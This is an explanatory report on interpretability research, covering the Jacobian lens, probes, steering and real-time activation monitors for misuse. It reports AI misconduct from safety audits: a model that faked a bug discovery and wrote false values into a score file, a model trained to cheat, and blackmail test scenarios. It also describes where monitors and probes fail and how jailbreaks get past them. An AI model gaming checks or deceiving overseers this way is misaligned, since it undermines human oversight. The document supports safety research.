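The norm function rescales the list of numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A person can then read the most probable words. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the readout directly, which works less well in earlier layers. When researchers ask the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains that word.

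The lens also supplies a direction for each token, so researchers can edit what they read. To exchange two concepts, they put the two directions into a matrix V, calculate the activation's coordinates c along them, and swap the coordinates:

h_new = h + V · (c_swapped − c)

Everything outside those two directions stays the same. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with an unspoken middle step, swapping that step for a randomly chosen alternative redirected the answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

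The "spider" direction might work only because it already contains some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each edit worked. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a related possibility in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A model might reach "Paris" by combining a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in layers makes this unlikely. His team's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B supported the core claims, though for some prompts the two kinds of swap were about equally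 effective.

Another experiment tested whether the lens captures the part of a concept that affects the model's answer. For 90 questions, the researchers built a direction for the middle step from average activations, without using the lens. They split this direction into a part made of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%. When the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%, so nearly four fifths of its effect had passed through the lens directions.

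### Removing concepts the model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations built from a few lens directions the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. To test what depends on it, they removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to write, because removing those would have affected its answers directly.

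Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent, and its scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation, while summarising, translation and sonnet writing fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems held up much better when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues infer that written steps can replace some of the content the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

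Coupling also varied with the task when the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it processed the question:

| Task | Unaltered model | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
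| Detect an inserted French sentence | Detected | Detected |

Across eight passages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often for every type of task, but the concept was coupled only to naming the language and to answers that required reasoning about it.

Ablating a concept can also cause the behaviour that the concept was helping to prevent. In 63 cases, a sentence hinted at something, such as France, and the model had to name something else of the same kind, such as another country. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the range of layers where the lens gives meaningful readings made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake. Removing an unrelated concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Removing "France" from later layers made the model less likely to name it, so testing only one set of layers would have led to the wrong conclusion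 about the other.

Edits along lens directions often fail, and a failure is hard to interpret. In another test, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts about a country, month, animal or number. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers, where the lens direction was only weakly active before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere or represent them along directions that the lens does not find. Nanda expects errors in the lens to matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and a stronger edit to compensate also amplifies the error in the direction.

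*Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, relays the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objections to the larger theory. Hoel notes that the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that open models show no clear division into input, workspace and output layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the overlap with the logit lens, but report that removing a middle step along its Jacobian lens direction changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing it along the logit lens direction. They also concede that they drew the boundary between workspace and output layers partly after seeing the results. The evidence from the swaps doesn't depend on whether the J-space resembles a workspace in the brain.

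### What the lens showed before misaligned actions

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to recorded runs from Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one run, the model failed to find a bug in the core of an operating system, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another run, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values.

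They also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained in ways that led it to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of its replies, even when the request gave it no reason to deceive. A comparison model without that training showed almost none of these words.

Such words may also appear when no harmful action follows. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 unaltered runs. The 22% rate in the emotion study came from the early snapshot. The lens showed that the model represented coercion as an option, but not whether it would act on it.

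The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario. To check whether the model avoided blackmail because it recognised the test, the researchers removed a set of such words from its activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 altered runs (7%) and in none of the equally many unaltered runs. If removing the words had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered runs about once in 10,000 times. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they came from only six prompts. The researchers also did not compare these results with runs from which they had removed equally many unrelated words, so some of the increase may be due to general disruption of the model.

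A training experiment provides a better control. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work with a question, and then tested it without interruptions. In 27 transcripts, an agent had planted a fake bug, and the model had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing 176 words related to ethics and reflection from its activations raised the score to 0.22, undoing about 83% of the improvement. The same removal left the untrained model at 0.25, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On a second test, which used role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, the removal reversed only part of the gain.

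### Artificial scenarios and artificial strengths

Blackmail tests combine a threat to the model with compromising information about the person making the threat, which rarely happens in ordinary work. The lens results add another reason for caution, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the scenario as contrived and says the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising it. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model still refused in most runs after the ablation, often because it judged blackmail to be wrong. They conclude that recognising the test was one of several causes of its good behaviour.

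More realistic tests reduce the problem. When researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to resemble real use, the average lens-based score for recognising a test fell in all eleven, and by a statistically significant amount in eight. The audit cases are also closer to ordinary work than the blackmail scenario, but for those the researchers report only which concepts the lens showed, not the effect of removing them.

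Steering can also push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce. In the experiment on preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues used a strength of 0.5, adding a vector half as long as the average activation. Their best evidence that the effect reflects the model's normal workings is that it matches the unsteered preferences. Swaps and ablations partly avoid this problem because they rearrange or remove values already present in the activation. But the resulting combination may still be unusual, and the swaps at double strength change the activation even more.

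Researchers also cannot assume that pushing a concept half as hard has half the effect. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether concepts enter the J-space gradually or all at once. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. If concepts such as desperation behave similarly, a weak push may do nothing and a slightly stronger one may change the action.

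### Whether the concept caused this particular action

Steering shows that a concept can cause an action, but the concept may have played no part in a given case. If the percentages for Gemma4-31B are exact and adding "desperate" never prevents blackmail, then 86 of every 89 steered runs that end in blackmail would have done so without steering, and steering made the difference in only 3. By the same reasoning, removing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of the test accounts for nearly all of its 13 blackmail attempts, because the unaltered model made none.

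These are shares across many runs, but an investigator usually wants to explain a single run. The closest available test is to return to the point just before the action, keep all the earlier text, remove the concept and let the model continue many times. If the action becomes much rarer than in unaltered continuations from the same point, it probably depended on the concept. If it stays as common, the concept may have been irrelevant, the removal may have been incomplete, or another process may have taken over. Gurnee and colleagues report the word "manipulation" at the moment Opus 4.6 edited the score file, but they report no such test for that run, so it is still unknown whether the model would have made the same edit without that concept.

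## Does every concept that can be read also drive behaviour?

Not every concept that can be read drives behaviour. The experiments on Claude show that some concepts drive actions, but in several other models, probes detect a concept almost perfectly while steering along the same direction leaves the behaviour unchanged. These failures do not prove that the concept is unused, because steering can fail even when the model uses the concept.

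### Near-perfect probes, no effect on behaviour

The largest collection of such failures comes from Xun, who tested six sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between step 1,000 and step 143,000 of training. The four families of tasks covered the answer format itself, distracting cues, conflict with a learned habit, and interference from a similar but wrong pattern. Xun scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random case with the property a higher score than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. From step 1,000 on, every probe reached at least 0.990 on the development data and at least 0.982 on the final test.

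The models' answers lagged far behind. Xun also computed an AUROC from each model's own scores for the possible answers. In the largest model it was 0.524 at step 1,000, barely better than guessing, and it passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, meaning that its effect lay within two standard deviations of the random edits used for comparison. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps, so pushing the activation towards the answer made the answer less likely. The only positive effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. If steering never had an effect, about two of the 48 results would still fall outside the two-standard-deviation range by chance.

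Over the same training run, the variable's presence along the probe direction grew 57-fold in the largest model. Xun infers that the model writes the variable into its activations more strongly as training goes on, while its later layers use it less. But the null results for the two largest models are limited evidence, because a typical random edit moved those models' answer scores by about 0.03. The largest steering effect anywhere in the study, at the standard strength, was 0.016, and the experiment could not have detected an effect of that size in those models.

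Xun had also planned two tests before collecting the data, one of whether control begins earlier or later in larger models and one of whether it develops steadily over training. Both were inconclusive. A repeat on OLMo-2, another family of models with public checkpoints, gave weaker results in the same direction. Because it covered only two model sizes, Xun's rules allowed a verdict no stronger than "weak". Xun found the pattern in research models on narrow tasks and does not present it as a law.

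Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in a task closer to a real decision. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still open, like a fall in the price of shares they hold, or already settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to build a direction for this distinction in Google's Gemma 3 4B. On new pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction 91% of the time. They then used the direction to steer the model while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or "open".

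The direction's reading was higher on the kinds of prompt that led to larger bets, but there is no sign that it contributed to the bets. When the reading was one standard deviation higher, the model bet 84 francs more on average, so the direction would have looked influential without the steering test. The difference fell to 5 francs, which is indistinguishable from zero, once Walsh and Barkett accounted for the topic, the size of the earlier outcome and other features of the prompts.

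In agents, too, a concept may be readable without driving behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies medical errors, cites work on tool-calling agents in which a probe scored 99% but the model still failed to act.

### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Training a probe gives weight to any number that helps detect the concept, including one that only helps cancel noise. Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not, and n is noise unrelated to the concept. The direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe, because its score is (c + n) − n = c. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is a worse probe because its score still contains n.

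Suppose the log-odds of acting are the sum of the two numbers. Steering along the perfect probe's direction by adding (1, −1) to the activation changes the sum by 1 − 1 = 0, so the log-odds stay the same. Adding (1, 0) raises them by 1. The concept drives the action in this model, but an experimenter who steered only along the probe direction would conclude that it doesn't.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in three real models from different developers. They built a series of directions that runs from a noise-cancelling probe to the plain difference between averages:

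w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among cases of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes w correct strongly for that variation, and a very large λ leaves w pointing along Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker set each one's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

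For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But the best steering direction lay closer to the plain difference than to the probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering with the probe had only 21–64% of the plain difference's effect for truthfulness but worked about as well for sentiment, so two directions can differ without much practical effect.

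Bajwa and Poesio compared three methods of finding a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the plain difference, logistic regression, and an attention probe, a form of logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token. The table shows their results on test data unlike the training data. The steering figures are normalised indirect effects at double strength, measured on the model's yes-or-no judgement of a transcript.

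| Behaviour | Measure | Plain difference | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (role-play) | Detection, AUROC | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| | Steering | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes (real conversations) | Detection, AUROC | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| | Steering | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy (arithmetic) | Detection, AUROC | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| | Steering | 0.40 | Within 0.07 of 0 | 0.77 |

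For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the plain difference steered best. Bajwa and Poesio report the reverse for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. Their best detector was a version of the plain difference that uses only the last token, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the attention probe steered best. But they never steered with the last-token version. Of the three directions they tested for both detection and steering, the attention probe was best at both, so the sycophancy results don't show that the best direction for detection differs from the best one for steering. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that part of the reversal comes from the data. The replies follow a template and differ only near the end, so averaging over all their tokens dilutes the difference.

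As with high stakes, steering for deception changed the model's judgement more than its conduct. In the role-play test, the plain difference moved the judgement by 0.35, but a second model gave the steered model's replies the same average deception rating as before, 6.71 out of 10. Steering for sycophancy at normal strength raised the average rating of the replies from 1.04 to 9.42, but made the model less likely to judge a transcript sycophantic. At double strength the replies were incoherent and the rating fell back to 1. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody compared the second model's ratings with human ratings.

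### What the later layers respond to

Even a direction without any noise-cancelling part has an effect only if the later layers respond to it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured this sensitivity in four models and found it concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the number available. They also split the effect of a small push v on a concept into three factors:

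change in the concept's probability ≈ sd(Jv) · sd(r) · corr(r, Jv)

J is the Jacobian of the next-token scores, calculated for one context at a time instead of averaged over many as in the Jacobian lens. The list r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the scores. The second, responsiveness, is low if the context makes the concept's words very unlikely, or if they already have nearly all the probability. The third, alignment, is whether the changes favour those words over others. Across 50 concepts, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, a push towards a concept could suppress it.

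The best direction for a concept also varied with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A successful steering test in one context is therefore limited evidence that the same direction will work in another. These experiments measured which words the model favoured, so the results may not hold for choices between tool calls.

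Developers can reduce the mismatch when they train the probe. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the directions with the highest capacity. This improved the probes' steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes therefore put some of their weight on directions that have little effect on the later layers.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of a truth probe that affect a model's choice from those that don't. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to be deceptive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements while the probe read layer 20. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from 16,384. They ranked these features by how closely they lined up with the probe, and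 separately by how strongly the model's choice responded to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, where chance would produce fewer than one. The other 88 of the probe's top 100 were not among the 100 features that most affected the model's choice.

Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers, and removing 16 changed 13%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The gap was narrower on statements not used to rank the features, where removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model more honest.

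Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of the answers, so this probe was coupled to the behaviour, even though many of the features most closely aligned with it contributed little. The result comes from one model at one layer. When Tiwari and colleagues tried the method on a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, too little for a useful test.

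Some directions can both detect a behaviour and control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B formats data, which it normally wraps in unwanted markup. A single direction detected the markup and, when they added it, removed the markup from every reply. When they asked about invented places, a probe separated invented from real names perfectly from layer 5 on, but steering along the plain difference made the model refuse less and fabricate more. So the plain difference doesn't always steer well either. The direction that did produce refusals was at 83 degrees to one of their detection directions, though they warn that such an angle doesn't predict whether steering will work.

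*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers 24 families of concepts, reports that steering had no effect where a concept was present in the model but its direction did not line up with the words the model could produce.

### What a failed edit leaves open

Xun's null results come from adding one direction at one layer. Xun chose this simple edit to test whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering, and says the results are not evidence against editing the model's parameters or training a more elaborate intervention. Another direction for the same concept might also work, as the example with two numbers shows.

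The edit may come too late in the forward pass if it is made where the probe is most accurate. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of input, reports that steering generally works best before the layer where a probe reads best. By that layer, the rest of the network may be less able to act on a change.

The edit may also be at the wrong token. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated the effect of pushing towards "green" at each position. A push at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of a push at the end. Walsh and Barkett edited only the final token, at layer 18, which would leave intact any copies of the same information at earlier tokens or in other layers.

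Walsh and Barkett's null result may be due to weak steering. They reject this explanation because steering the opposite way did not reverse the effect, but steering too weak to matter in one direction would also do nothing in the other. When they asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 12%. This check used a slightly different direction and some faulty prompts, but it suggests that steering barely changed the concept. If so, the unchanged bets are little evidence about whether the concept matters.

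Small experiments can also miss real effects. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction behind a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.778, but ablating its direction cut the rate of these reversals by about a quarter (4.8 percentage points). Ablation had no detectable effect in a smaller Qwen model, whose probe failed the paper's quality threshold, or in Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe barely passed it.

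They conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. Three ablations are weak evidence for that, and Xun's near-perfect probes are evidence against it as a general rule. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller Qwen model runs from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase, so the true effect of ablation in that model could be as large as in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Warning signs and levers

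A concept's reading is a warning sign if it tends to be higher when a harmful action is more likely. A warning sign is enough for an operator who wants to hold a suspicious tool call at a gate, because the gate stops the call whatever caused it. Steering the model away from the action requires a coupled concept, meaning one that drives the model's behaviour.

Probes can give useful warnings even without proof that the concepts they read cause the behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for sabotage outperformed every text monitor that saw only a model's actions, at a fraction of the cost. The probes also worked in settings very different from their training data, though false alarms may be a problem in real use.

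Suppose a developer trains a probe on runs in which an agent deleted backups without permission, and the disk was nearly full in all of those runs. The probe may have learned to detect a full disk. If so, it will flag routine cleaning on full disks and miss an unauthorised deletion on a half-empty one.

Bajwa and Poesio trained a logistic-regression probe on invented single messages to detect high stakes. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught 86% of the high-stakes cases among similar messages, but only 5% among real conversations of several turns.

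Deception probes have similar weaknesses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that these probes pick up spurious correlations and flag honest replies as deceptive. The choice of contrasting instructions for the training data explained about 71% of the variation in performance. A single universal probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception with hindsight raised it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes for those kinds. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, prompted a model to play contrasting characters and extracted the main directions along which its activations differed. Probes restricted to these directions generalised better across ten test datasets than probes trained on the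 raw activations.

There is more reason to trust a warning sign when the concept it tracks also drives the action, because the signal should then appear whenever the model acts through that concept. But a model may take the same action without using that concept. In Qwen2.5-7B, about three quarters of the reversals remained after Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the concept's direction, so a monitor for that concept alone might miss many of them.

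The distinction also matters when an operator checks whether a repair has worked. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the shared features changed far more answers than removing the probe-only features, yet it shifted the probe's score by only about 5%, compared with 24%. An operator who sees the score fall after an intervention therefore still has to test what the model does.

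## How does a monitor read a model's activations while it runs?

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while the model is in use. It copies some of the activations the model already computes, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For this purpose, the score only has to indicate a possible problem.

Most of the monitors described below target misuse, in which a user tries to get harmful help from the model. Fewer target misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an agent deleting backups that nobody asked it to touch. Both kinds of monitor work in much the same way, but they are trained on different examples. A probe trained on malicious requests may miss an agent that misbehaves while carrying out a harmless request.

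In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which they built to catch people who use the company's model Beam for criminal hacking. Their requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, because a security team testing its own network asks for many of the same steps as someone breaking into another company's.

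### Scoring a token

Developers must first choose which activations to copy. Iris copies only the input to layer 26 of Beam (counting from zero), which is 5,120 numbers per token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also uses one layer, from the middle of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations of every layer of Anthropic's Claude into one list. The researchers tested their probes on recorded jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. About 1.4% got past the all-layer probe, and more got past probes that used fewer layers.

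A linear probe gives the simplest score:

score_t = w·h_t + b

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score is in log-odds. The probe stores nothing between tokens, but it still picks up some of the earlier text because the model's attention has carried information from earlier tokens into h_t.

An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far:

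score_t = Σ exp(q·z_i) · (v·z_i) / Σ exp(q·z_i)

Both sums run over every token i up to t, and z_i is a shortened version of the activation at token i. The product v·z_i is the token's own score, and exp(q·z_i) is its weight. Training sets q and v. When a new token arrives, the software only updates two running totals, so the computation per token doesn't grow as the conversation gets longer.

A recurrent probe keeps a memory m, which it revises at each token:

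m_t = (1 − g_t) · m_(t−1) + g_t · c_t, with score_t = w·m_t + b

The probe computes two lists from the current token. The first, c_t, is the proposed new content. The second, g_t, contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each memory entry to replace. When a number in g_t is close to 0, the matching memory entry barely changes, so something a user wrote thousands of tokens ago can still affect the score.

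Iris is a recurrent probe of this kind, called a minGRU. It first reduces the 5,120 numbers to 64, then updates a memory of 128 numbers that starts at zero in each conversation. The probe has 349,697 parameters, about 94% of them in the reduction step. It produces a score at every token, including those in the user's messages, the tool results and the model's reasoning.

Alfano and colleagues trained six probe designs on the same data and compared their AUROC, measured only over the range where a probe flags at most 10% of harmless cases and rescaled so that guessing still gives 0.5. On short passages, Iris, the recurrent probe, scored 0.884, a non-linear probe without memory 0.835 and an attention probe 0.786. Two other designs with a recurrent memory scored within 0.01 of Iris. On whole conversations, Iris, the non-linear probe and the attention probe scored closer together, at 0.950, 0.939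 and 0.930, so the memory mainly helps to locate the harm within a conversation. The memory also needs a lot of training data. With 10,000 labelled passages, Iris did no better than the probe without memory.

### Pooling scores over a long conversation

A linear probe produces thousands of scores in a conversation, and the monitor has to turn them into one decision. Suppose that harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score 6, and the alarm sounds when the combined score is above 0. Suppose also that an attention probe has learned to give each harmful token about 20 times the weight of a harmless one.

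| Pooling rule | 1,000 tokens, 20 harmful in a row | 100,000 tokens, 20 harmful in a row | 1,000 harmless tokens, one stray score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.84 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.33 | −1.97 | −1.84 |
| Highest single token | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Highest average over 16 tokens | 6 | 6 | −1.5 |

The plain average misses both attacks. Attention catches the attack in the short conversation but misses the one in the long conversation, where the many harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Taking the highest token score catches both attacks but also raises a false alarm over a single odd token. Taking the highest average over a short window catches both attacks and avoids the false alarm.

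Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems with Gemini, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Their monitor checks prompts for misuse but does not check replies. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. They made the long prompts by placing a request before, after or between whole code repositories.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
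|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token for each of several learned scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within windows of 10 tokens, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for such long texts don't fit in the training hardware's memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore preferred the version with short windows. Because a probe's training starts from random weights, its results depend partly on chance, so they trained each design 100 times and kept the run that did best on validation data. This helped much less than choosing a better design.

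Cunningham and colleagues average the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token can't raise an alarm. In use, they replace this with a running average that each new score shifts slightly, so the server has to store only one number per conversation. Iris doesn't need this smoothing because its memory already combines evidence from several tokens.

### Labelling passages instead of conversations

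A probe learns from examples labelled harmful or safe. Developers usually give one label to a whole exchange or conversation, even though much of a conversation labelled harmful may be harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges that open with the same innocent text, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm towards 0.5 during the shared opening, before anything harmful has happened.

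Their remedy is to weight the tokens unequally when they calculate the training error:

error = Σ a_t · error_t, with a_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ exp(s_i/τ)

Here s_t is the smoothed score at token t, error_t is the penalty for a wrong prediction there, and τ sets how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score with little penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, which suits a monitor that reads a reply as the model writes it, because one false alarm can cut the reply off.

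Alfano and colleagues used a language model to divide each recorded conversation into short chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. A second procedure then applies a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's policy on cyber misuse to each chunk and the conversation before it. When an answer is uncertain, the procedure moves to more specific questions or follows both branches. It labels a chunk only if every branch leads to the same verdict. Unlabelled chunks stay in the training data as context, but the probe's scores on them don't count.

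When a chunk contains both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads up to it, an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct. If the label covered only the command, training would penalise the probe for the early alarm that an operator most wants.

The training set held 1,041,072 labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations, about 22% of them harmful. Within each chunk, Iris uses nearly the same weighting as Cunningham and colleagues, with τ set to 0.1. A token that scores one point above its neighbour gets about 22,000 times the neighbour's weight, so training concentrates on the highest-scoring token in the chunk. In a safe chunk, that is the token most likely to cause a false alarm.

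To test the value of these labels, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical recurrent probes with one label per conversation. In one matched pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at detecting harmful requests and 0.863 at detecting harmful assistance, where guessing scores 0.5. The probe trained on conversation labels scored 0.641 and 0.614. It was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947. One label per conversation could be enough for an operator who only wants to review suspicious accounts, but a gate that has to hold one tool call and let the next through needs chunk labels.

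Language models produced all of these labels, and the same procedure labelled the test data. The researchers inspected chunks that Iris had flagged but the labels marked as harmless, in conversations that also contained harm. Many of these chunks appeared to be harmful.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm but also interrupts more honest users. Alfano and colleagues set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance, because harmless requests and harmless assistance get different scores. They then shifted both thresholds together until the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in the validation data. A conversation counts as flagged if any chunk crosses its threshold.

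When limited to flagging 5% of harmless conversations, Iris detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in new conversations. Kimi K3, the best of the three text monitors at that limit, detected 72.7%. With a 1% limit, Iris detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%. The limits apply to validation data, and on the test data Iris flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations at the 5% setting.

The gap between the two monitors almost disappears for whole conversations, where Iris caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. Iris also had the advantage of training on a million examples labelled under the policy, while Kimi K3 got only the written policy and one call per chunk. Part of the gap on chunks arises because Iris raised more false alarms, flagging 10.8% of harmless chunks against Kimi K3's 7.2%. But Iris still scored higher, 0.884 against 0.781, when the researchers compared the two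 over the same range of false-alarm rates.

In one test conversation, a user tells the agent to overwrite a file of a company's billing data with random bytes, so that nobody can recover the original, and presents this as routine clean-up. Iris flagged the request, then the agent's reasoning and the command that followed. Kimi K3 scored the request 55 out of 100 and the agent's part 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73, so it flagged neither. Alfano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference between the two monitors. A language model simulated the tools, so no real data were at stake.

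Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on honest questions about security 2. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they want to block almost no ordinary users. An operator whose agent can delete production databases might reasonably give misses more weight, at least for the tools that can delete data.

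### Running inside the serving software

Companies that offer language models run them on serving software, which processes many users' requests together on the same graphics processors (GPUs). The monitor has to collect activations from inside this software without slowing it down much. Alfano and colleagues added Iris to two widely used open-source serving programs, SGLang and vLLM.

The arithmetic is very cheap. Iris needs about 688,000 operations per token, whereas Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, needs roughly 208 billion for each new token it processes as a text monitor. But moving data and coordinating the two programs also take time. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four GPUs and 64 users at once:

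| Set-up | Loss of output per second | Median time for a complete response |
|---|---|---|
| No probe, four GPUs | – | 3.16 seconds |
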